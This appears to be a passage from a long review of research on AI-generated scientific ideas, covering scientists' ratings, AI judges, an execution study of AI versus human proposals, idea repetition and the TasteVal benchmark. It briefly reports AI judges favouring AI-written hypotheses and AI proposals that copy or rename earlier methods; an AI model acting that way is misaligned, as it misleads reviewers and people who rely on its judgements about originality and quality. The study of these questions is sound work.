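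Automatic checks caught little of this. The agent searched for similar papers and compared them with each proposal, but this check removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on 480 proposals they had deliberately copied from known papers with the help of GPT-4o. A model given both the proposal and its source recognized the copying 89% of the time, but models that had to search for the source succeeded in only 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they gave it. The hardest step is finding the source paper, and human reviewers are also most likely to fail there.

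### What scientists would pursue themselves

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists whether they would pursue an idea in their own future work, whereas conference-style reviewers score other people's ideas.

They collected 121,640 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science posted online since 2023. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses from each paper. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to stating those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. These models came out between late 2023 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and o3. Most were newer than the one in the 2024 study, but all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

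Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to each rate five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. About one in 20 of those invited (5,259) gave usable ratings, 25,139 sets in all. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, though they may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

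The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison. The survey therefore can't show whether they would have preferred human ideas. It does show which AI ideas they preferred. In simplified form, Bao and colleagues estimate:

willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty + 1.28 × similarity − 0.16 × seniority + other terms

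The first four terms compare an idea with the others that the same scientist rated. Similarity is how closely the AI hypothesis matches the scientist's own hypotheses in wording and content. Seniority is the scientist's citation rank within their field, from 0 to 1.

Of the three ratings, probability mattered most to scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis. If a scientist rated one hypothesis a point less likely than another, they had to rate it about two and a half points more novel to be equally willing to pursue it. The preference for likely hypotheses was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there.

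Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them than others with the same ratings. With these effects combined, scientists were roughly 0.2 points more willing to pursue a hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to their own on the similarity scale.

In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). The two studies covered different fields and used different statistics, but the difference makes sense, because a scientist who pursues an exciting idea loses months if it fails, a risk reviewers don't take. A laboratory that ranks proposals by reviewers' overall scores may end up favoring ideas that its own staff don't want to work on.

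Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility or probability. Bao and colleagues say the quality of the ideas does not explain this reluctance. The average gap between the least and most cited scientists in a field is small, at 0.16 points on a nine-point scale. It comes mostly from social science, where the gap was about 0.51 points when each field was estimated separately, compared with 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology. Senior scientists may distrust AI, or they may have enough projects of their own. Only a survey that also offered them human ideas could separate these explanations.

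Social scientists gave AI hypotheses the lowest ratings on all three criteria, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have less to base hypotheses on in fields where researchers disagree about basic theory, but they offer this as an interpretation rather than a finding.

### AI judges and a model trained on scientists' ratings

Scientists' time is expensive, so Bao and colleagues tested whether AI judges could give the same ratings. They gave the scientists' instructions to three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. Deep Research came closest to the scientists' ratings, but no model's ratings correlated with theirs at more than 0.35 on any criterion.

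Scientists rated weak hypotheses harshly, but the models acting as judges rarely gave low scores and put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling them to use extreme scores barely helped. The models also favoured hypotheses written by AI, even when they didn't know who had written them. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't confirm these gaps.

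Asking a judge to choose between two ideas works better than asking for scores. Bao and colleagues turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, in which the scientist had rated one hypothesis higher, and set 5,000 pairs aside as a test. They then trained a reward model on other pairs, starting from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It gives each hypothesis a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a scientist prefers A to B:

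P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If idea A scores one point more than idea B, the predicted chance that a scientist prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to raise the predicted chance of the scientists' actual preferences, and it moves the scores further apart for pairs that a scientist rated very differently.

| How often each judge matched the scientists | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
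|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, scoring ideas one by one | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Deep Research, comparing two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Reward model trained on all fields | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the four fields. Judges that scored ideas one by one did worse than chance, partly because they often gave both ideas the same score, and a tie could not match a preference for one of them.

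Bao and colleagues emphasize that the reward model improved on the strongest existing methods by up to 27%. That comparison leaves out AI judges that compared two ideas directly. When Deep Research judged ideas this way, the reward model beat it by only a point or two on novelty and did worse on feasibility in biology. But the direct judges' choices changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. Versions of the reward model trained on a single field did better where data were plentiful, and the biology version reached 69% on novelty.

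The team also reports that its reward models score higher than the rate at which human reviewers agree, which it puts at 61%. That figure comes from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, where reviewers read finished papers. The scientists in the survey judged short hypotheses about their own work, and because each hypothesis went only to the people who wrote one paper, the survey doesn't directly measure how often two scientists would agree. The general model also scored below 61% on feasibility in biology (57%) and chemistry (59%).

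Even if 61% were the right benchmark, it would be a low one. When two people agree on 61% of pairs, both are noisy judges of the verdict they share. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for panels, a judge who knew that verdict perfectly would agree with either person on about 70% of pairs. A model can therefore beat human agreement without having better taste than the people it learned from, because its scores reflect many people's preferences.

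AI judges had already performed poorly in the 2024 study. The best of five, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare pairs of ideas, agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 56% of the time. The same judge had correctly picked accepted conference papers in 71% of pairs, so success with papers was a poor predictor of success with untested ideas.

### Better study designs, weaker questions

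Most of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models released over several years, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. In its test, SnyderBench, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised and often worked with Hall.

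AI judges and doctoral students in American politics then made blind comparisons between each AI proposal and a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers. Hall and Myers chose students who did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which study design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answer to either. These two questions roughly separate experimental taste from problem choice.

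The models' designs improved abruptly. The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states usually differ in other ways too. Almost all the models released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's published designs. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule exposes some people to a policy but not others who are otherwise similar. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on design, 93%, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a news report on the test from the Chinese site DoNews.

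The models did much worse at choosing questions. No model from before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and neither did any OpenAI model, as 杨 also reports. Only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best designs but chose less valuable questions than some cheaper models.

Part of this contrast may come from comparing the models with Snyder. Highly cited papers mostly address questions that turned out to interest other researchers, so Snyder's questions had already proved interesting, unlike the models' questions. His designs had no such advantage. Many are decades old, and he had to carry them out with data he could get, while a model only had to describe a study.

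The student graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers give two possible explanations: models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or the quality of a political question may be too vague for anyone to aim at. People might also value a question partly because a person asked it, though graders who don't know who wrote a proposal would have to guess. Random grading would have put every model near 50%, so the low scores suggest that the graders shared some preference, if only a weak one. Until graders agree more, it would be hard to tell whether a model has become better at choosing questions.

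### Sameness among AI ideas

Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot tell how often an AI system repeats itself. Si and colleagues noticed this repetition when they used an AI agent to generate 4,000 ideas. They represented each idea as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding was too close to an earlier one. They gave the agent the titles of its previous ideas and told it not to repeat them, but new batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200.

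This removes much of the benefit of producing ideas in bulk. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 unrelated ideas would lie about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 only about 2.7. Gupta and Pruthi found that, even after duplicates were removed, the titles of AI proposals varied about three quarters as much as the titles of human papers on the same topics. A simple program that only counted words could tell the two kinds of title apart 94% of the time.

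In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied which kinds of ideas models repeat. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, then proposed their own ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those studies. A language model sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and method they used. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. No experts rated the ideas, so the study doesn't show which were better.

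| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Main gap is a missing link between separate lines of work | 12% | 47–64% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5% | 23–39% |

Even in the model closest to the human pattern, more than a third of the ideas would have to address a different kind of gap to match that pattern. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of one-sentence summaries of AI ideas but only 2% of summaries of human ideas. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

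The task itself may encourage models to combine ideas, since a model given several papers and told to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them. The human authors, by contrast, had years of failed attempts and half-finished projects to draw on. Chen and colleagues tried other instructions and longer summaries of the earlier papers, but the pattern remained. The human ideas also came from thousands of different teams and had all passed peer review, so one would expect them to vary more than ideas from any single source.

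It is unclear whether newer models are less repetitive. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, while hypotheses from other models clustered together. Chen and colleagues found more repetition when they turned on the reasoning mode of two models. The share of ideas about missing links rose from 50% to 71% with Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both results could be right, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. Proposals on very different subjects can be far apart in meaning even if they all suggest combining two existing methods.

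The models almost never proposed a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts that something has no effect, for example that a pollutant does not change how microbes spread. Such predictions can save other researchers from a dead end. Human researchers rarely propose them either, and only 0.8% of the papers in Bao and colleagues' collection contained at least one. Nearly all the models proposed one for fewer than 0.4% of papers, and every model did so significantly less often than the human researchers. For 91% of the papers that contained a null hypothesis, none of the 26 models proposed one.

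Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this from published research, where null results are scarce because scientists tend not to publish them. The papers' authors also had an advantage over the models, since they may have seen early results before settling on their hypotheses. Giving the models more of each paper's introduction, or letting them search the web, did not close the gap.

Null statements may be becoming scarcer in published work too. In 39 million papers in medicine and social science, Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts with no null statements was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. They cannot tell how many of those papers address questions chosen with AI, so the timing only suggests that AI contributed. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time are unlikely to correct the imbalance, because they cannot see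 from one proposal which kinds of idea are missing from the whole set.

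## Do highly rated AI ideas hold up when carried out?

In the only large study to test this, the AI ideas did not hold up. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 rating study, and the AI ideas lost their whole lead over the human ones. It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better.

### Forty-three projects

Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, and 43 of them finished a project, 19 on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. Of the rest, one stopped because the assigned idea was too vague to carry out, and 22 left for personal reasons. Each participant received an idea drawn at random within their chosen topics, without its author's name. Si and colleagues registered their design and hypotheses in advance.

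Each participant had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for finishing. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change they requested.

Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without being told who had come up with the idea. They read the paper, looked at the code and rated how closely the project followed the original plan. These ratings averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. Participants therefore seem to have carried out both kinds of idea with similar care.

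The reviewers may not always have been blind to the source of an idea. The printed paper on one AI idea, "Differential Confidence Mapping", names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source of the idea in an acknowledgement. If the reviewers received that version, they would have known that the idea came from an AI.

### What happened to the scores

| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
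|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's review scores between the proposal and the finished project. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. The human ideas' scores on the other three measures hardly changed. Reviewers had expected the AI methods to bring noticeable improvements on some tests (a 6 for effectiveness on the review form), but the finished projects scored between "mostly ineffective" (3) and "mixed results" (5).

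The difference between the two drops is statistically significant on all four measures. If execution affected both kinds of idea equally, a difference this large in the overall score would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

The human lead after execution is much less certain. It is not significant on any measure when each idea counts once. When Si and colleagues count all 181 reviews separately, it becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score, but not for novelty. Reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence, though, so counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is. This analysis also used one-sided tests for whether AI ideas did worse, which reach significance more easily than two-sided tests.

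Si and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that comparing an idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That would reduce the noise only if ideas with high scores before execution also tended to have high scores afterwards, and they hardly did. The difference in drops gives a clearer signal mainly because it adds two leads together. For the overall score:

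difference in drops = AI lead before + human lead after = 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35

Even if the finished projects had been equally good, the AI ideas' scores would have dropped 0.79 points more than the human ideas' scores. The study is therefore strong evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

### One idea from proposal to paper

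"Adaptive Contextual Pruning" is an AI-written method for dropping irrelevant passages from a long source. Before anyone tried it, reviewers gave it 6.0 overall, just above the threshold for a major conference, and 5.0 for expected effectiveness.

The participant tested it on government reports averaging about 7,400 words. The proposal called for GPT-4, but the participant used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Smaller open models often failed to give their ratings in the required format or got stuck in endless loops. The finished paper also omits two planned comparisons with methods that search the source for relevant passages.

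| | Pruning | Whole document | Document cut off at a fixed length | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference summary | 27.24 | 27.43 | 27.03 | 26.20 |
| Factual consistency | 85.33 | 85.35 | 86.67 | 84.16 |
| Relevance, scored from 1 to 5 by a model | 4.81 | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.69 |

The methods nearly tied, and even cutting the document off worked about as well as the others, so pruning had little room to show an advantage in this test. In the text of the paper, the participant mistakenly reports a small lead over the whole-document method in word overlap. In the table, the lower score belongs to the cut-off document.

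The planned analyses included a count of how often the model brought back a passage it had dropped. This would have helped show whether a model can predict which passages it will need, which was the main uncertainty in the proposal. The paper doesn't include the count, and the question remained open after about 100 hours of work.

Reviewers gave the finished project 4.8 for effectiveness, almost exactly what the earlier reviewers had predicted. One reviewer complained that the method was "very computationally expensive". A reader could have worked this out from the proposal, since the model rates its source again after every 100 tokens. The overall score fell to 5.0, just below the conference threshold.

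Other ideas' scores changed much more. "Differential Confidence Mapping" has a model choose which of two questions it could answer more confidently, and uses many such comparisons to correct the confidence it states in its answers. A standard correction brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than the idea did, and the idea's overall score fell from 5.3 to 2.3. But "Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation", an AI-written defence in which a model imagines possible attacks before it answers, scored 6.5 for effectiveness, where reviewers had expected 5.0. A human idea for making a model act as if it had no dangerous knowledge rose from 4.0 to 7.0 on the same measure.

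### Why the AI ideas fell further

**Changed experiments.** Participants made an average of 3.1 changes per project for AI ideas and 2.9 for human ideas. They dropped a planned evaluation by people from six AI ideas and no human ones. For "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", the participant used an AI judge instead of the planned native speakers, and a reviewer later criticized the lack of manual evaluation. The missing evaluations explain little of the overall pattern. When Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the average drop in the overall score for AI ideas was 2.01 points instead of 1.98.

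The changes may even have helped the AI ideas. Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that such small repairs can require good research judgement, which the human authors could have supplied themselves but the model probably could not. But participants repaired the human ideas too, filling in or changing the wording of prompts in 13 cases, compared with seven for the AI ideas.

Many reviewers of the proposals wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if the experiments worked. A score given on that condition is likely to fall once the results are in. But reviewers could make the same assumption about human ideas, whose effectiveness scores barely changed. The assumption therefore explains the larger drop for AI ideas only if reviewers gave those ideas more benefit of the doubt.

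The AI ideas' ratings may have fallen more than the human ideas' because the AI ideas had been selected more heavily. Choosing the most convincing of many texts favours good ideas, but also ideas that merely read well. If so, the ratings of human ideas chosen the same way would also fall, and those of AI ideas drawn at random from everything the agent wrote would fall less, but nobody has tested either prediction.

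Reviewers held finished projects to stricter standards than proposals. When Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject, reviewers of finished projects had written much more about weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and cost, which reviewers of proposals had mostly overlooked. The human ideas faced the same standards, and their overall score fell by 0.63 points while their other scores held steady. If stricter standards lowered the AI ideas' overall score by the same amount, they explain about a third of its drop.

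They could have hurt the AI ideas more than the human ones, because the AI plans for measuring success were weaker. Participants changed measures 13 times in the 24 AI projects and five times in the 19 human ones. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that the participant said did not exist.

The fall in novelty scores is surprising because running experiments doesn't make an idea less new. Ideas that lost points overall usually lost points for novelty too (the correlation between the two changes was 0.81), so disappointed reviewers may have marked projects down on everything. Reviewers may also find it easier to recognize an old method under a new name when they read a finished paper. Gupta and Pruthi found such renamed methods in proposals from the same agent.

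Unusually high scores are partly due to luck, so a second measurement tends to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean. Si and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing ideas at random instead of carrying out only the highest-rated ones, but the AI ideas they drew happened to have scored above average and the human ideas below. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ones.

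If the first scores had been pure luck, the AI ideas would have fallen by about 0.5 points and the human ideas would have risen by about 0.3. Together, these changes would account for 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the drops in AI and human scores. The same calculation accounts for less than half of the difference on each of the other measures. The true share is smaller because the first scores were not pure luck.

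Repeated ratings of the same idea also suggest that noise alone does not lower average scores. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University score one human-written idea twice, usually a few weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. Individual scores varied a lot, with a consistency of 0.59 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. But the average rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance.

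People who carried out AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, and those with human ideas spent 113. The people with AI ideas were at least as qualified, since they knew their topics slightly better and had a median of 11 papers, compared with five in the other group. Less time may have made the AI projects worse, or weak ideas may have given people less to do. Both groups received similar ratings for code quality and for following the plan, which makes careless work a less likely explanation. But with only 43 projects, a few unusually good or bad participants could still affect the averages.

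None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap. Most likely, reviewers expected too much of the AI methods, and weaker plans for testing them widened the gap.

### Could reviewers tell which ideas would succeed?

A laboratory choosing among AI proposals needs to know whether highly rated ones do better than the others when carried out. Si and colleagues report the correlation between ideas' scores before and after execution, which directly measures the validity of the initial ratings.

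| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Reviewers predicted an average effectiveness of 4.83 for the human ideas, close to the actual 4.78. But their predictions were almost no help in telling which of those ideas would work, because the correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was only 0.02.

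These correlations are very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the overall score runs from −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. Even the −0.32 for excitement, which would mean that AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to turn out less exciting, could easily be due to chance.

Disagreement between reviewers also lowers the correlations. Suppose that any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34, the figure estimated earlier from 61% agreement, and that three people review each proposal and four review each finished project. The averages then have reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.67. Even if the shared verdict on a proposal matched the shared verdict on the finished project perfectly, the observed correlation would be only

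√(0.61 × 0.67) = 0.64

For AI ideas, the top of the range is half of that. The data are therefore evidence against reviewers having excellent foresight about AI ideas, but they are consistent with moderate foresight. For human ideas, they rule out very little. The results fit a validity of zero as well as a validity of 0.3, which would make a panel's top choice modestly better than average.

### A narrow test that nobody seems to have repeated

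All 43 ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. Results might differ for ideas that need large datasets, new models or laboratory work. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model. Newer models may be better at predicting what will work, or they may only write more persuasive proposals.

The human ideas were not a demanding comparison. Thane points out that their final overall score of 4.0 means "rejection for major AI conferences" on the review form, and suspects that researchers with a brilliant idea would have kept it for themselves. Thane also argues that the best few AI ideas matter more than the average. Thane counted three reviews of AI projects, out of 96, in the plotted scores that gave an overall 7, the score for a good idea that a major conference would accept. But a single high score may only mean that one reviewer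 was unusually enthusiastic.

The rule against changing the method also made the projects unlike ordinary research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) argues that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the researchers started with, because they revise it as results come in. Participants could not do this, so the study tested only the original ideas. Some weak ideas, human or AI, might have become good ones if participants could have revised them after failed experiments.

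Li and Chen also found that rewritten ideas do not always look better on paper. They used 26 pairs, each with an idea its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of that idea. A judge who saw only the texts preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

Si and colleagues presented their study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. No one appears to have repeated it with newer models or in another field, probably partly because of the cost. At the stated rates, paying participants and reviewers cost about $123,000, not including computing.

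The closest studies from 2026 rated proposals that nobody carried out, so they don't show whether highly rated AI ideas hold up. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), experts rated AI and human research plans for eight projects as comparable overall, but preferred the human plan in five of them. *IdeaTaste* found that proposals by newer models scored 11 points lower overall than papers published in 2026, with the largest weakness in execution. Its reviewers also judged 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers to be AI-generated, so style may have influenced their scores.

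*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer, because it compares AI-generated economics research with human work and measures the quality of ideas and execution separately. The AI work trailed by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution, which fits the view that weak ideas hold such projects back more than poor execution does. But AI produced the whole study in each case, and nobody had scored the ideas beforehand, so the result doesn't establish whether reviewers would have overrated them.

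Success with a few selected projects does not show whether highly rated ideas generally hold up either. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), one of three AI-written papers scored well enough for a conference workshop, which has a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference. A proper repetition would need dozens of ideas, including ones that reviewers disliked. It may become affordable if AI agents can run the experiments. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that Si and other colleagues took up this approach in 2026.

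## Can short experiments replace judgement?

Each project in Si and colleagues' execution study took an expert about 103 hours. If AI agents could run a useful first experiment for a few dollars, a laboratory would have less need to guess which ideas will work. It could try them all and keep the ones that did well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the sheer volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

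Short experiments can replace judgement only if researchers can run many of them quickly and the results predict those of longer experiments. Many AI experiments are programs that run unattended on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, so researchers can test ideas faster than a biologist who has to grow cells and can't try hundreds of ideas in a week. It is harder to show that an idea that wins a short experiment will also win a longer or larger one.

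### Hundreds of ideas, tried automatically

After the study in which people carried out AI ideas by hand, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. In their system, a language model proposes ideas in plain words, a model turns each idea into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of GPUs runs the changed programs. Its two tasks were to improve how a small model learns to solve mathematics problems in a fixed training time, and to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible.

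The system searched in batches of 50 ideas for the mathematics problem and 80 for the training-speed problem. From the second batch on, some ideas were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the rest had to be completely different from earlier attempts. Variants made up about half of the batch at first, and their share grew with each batch. After ten batches, each model had proposed 500 ideas for the first problem and 800 for the second.

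| | Accuracy in mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics the search matched a good student, but in training speed it was far behind the best specialists. The human result in mathematics came from a student on a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The training speed record came from a public leaderboard and was more than nine times faster than the search's best idea.

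Feedback from earlier experiments helped. When GPT-5 wrote 240 ideas for the training-speed problem without seeing any results, its best idea was clearly worse than the best of 240 from the search. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas. The winning mathematics idea was also modest. Sonnet found that a simpler version of the standard training method worked better here, and then tuned its settings precisely.

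Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They used each experiment's result as the reward and gave zero to ideas that failed to run. The average idea improved from 25% to 34% accuracy on the mathematics problem, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. A higher average is of little use to a laboratory looking for one excellent idea. With training, the model proposed more low-risk ideas. On the training-speed problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

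The experiments' results depended on how well the ideas were programmed as well as on the ideas themselves. Sonnet successfully ran 84% of its own mathematics ideas, while GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ones. A system that discards whatever fails to run will therefore favour ideas that are easy to program. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas would also help larger models or work on other data.

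### How TasteVal measures experimental taste

Even when experiments are short, someone has to choose which one to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, published in October 2026, to measure how well people and models make that choice.

The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. Another agent, the Coder, programs and runs each experiment and reports what happened. The Coder always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in results should come from the choice of experiments. One monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder offers advice or interpretation.

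Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but they published a task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on that text predicts new text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, so that later experiments can show how much filtering helps.

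Each attempt allowed 40 hours of computation on one GPU and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to read up on the subject first. They compared each model's average score over six attempts with the best human attempt on each task, which is a demanding standard.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach the same score

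Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and the model passes 1.0 after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If instead the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

This comparison is uninformative for models far below the experts, and it ignores anything a better model achieves after passing the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multiples of the expert standard. The conversion rates differ by up to a factor of nine between tasks, which is one reason the margins of error are wide.

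| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, where the best expert scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best experts, and its interval lies above 1. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so those models may be no better than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

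The frontier models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

These two trends can both hold because progress on a task usually slows down. An expert might reach 0.95 after 20 hours and need another 20 to reach 1.0. A model that is always about 5% ahead would reach 1.0 after 20 hours and finish at 1.05. It would be twice as efficient as the expert, but its final result would be hardly better. A laboratory short of computing time should care about the efficiency multiplier, but one that wants the best possible result should pay more attention to the final score.

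The experts still had some better habits. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varies by chance alone, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable often bundled several training runs into one experiment and so rarely abandoned an idea halfway.

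### A problem and a score supplied in advance

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick and reliable feedback. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and every task fits on a single GPU. They warn that models may therefore look better on these tasks than they would in frontier AI research, which uses far more computation and seldom has a clear measure of progress.

The scoring measure was hidden in four of the tasks to test how much the models depended on it. The Researcher still knew the general goal, but not how the work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the measure when they did the tasks, so 0.54 probably understates how well Opus 5.0 would compare with experts who couldn't.

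TasteVal leaves out problem choice, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), LessWrong writer frmsaul similarly notes that for all "number-go-up" tasks, which have an easily checked numerical result, people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. frmsaul nevertheless wants more such tasks in AI safety, since handing them to AI would free researchers for work that is harder to measure.

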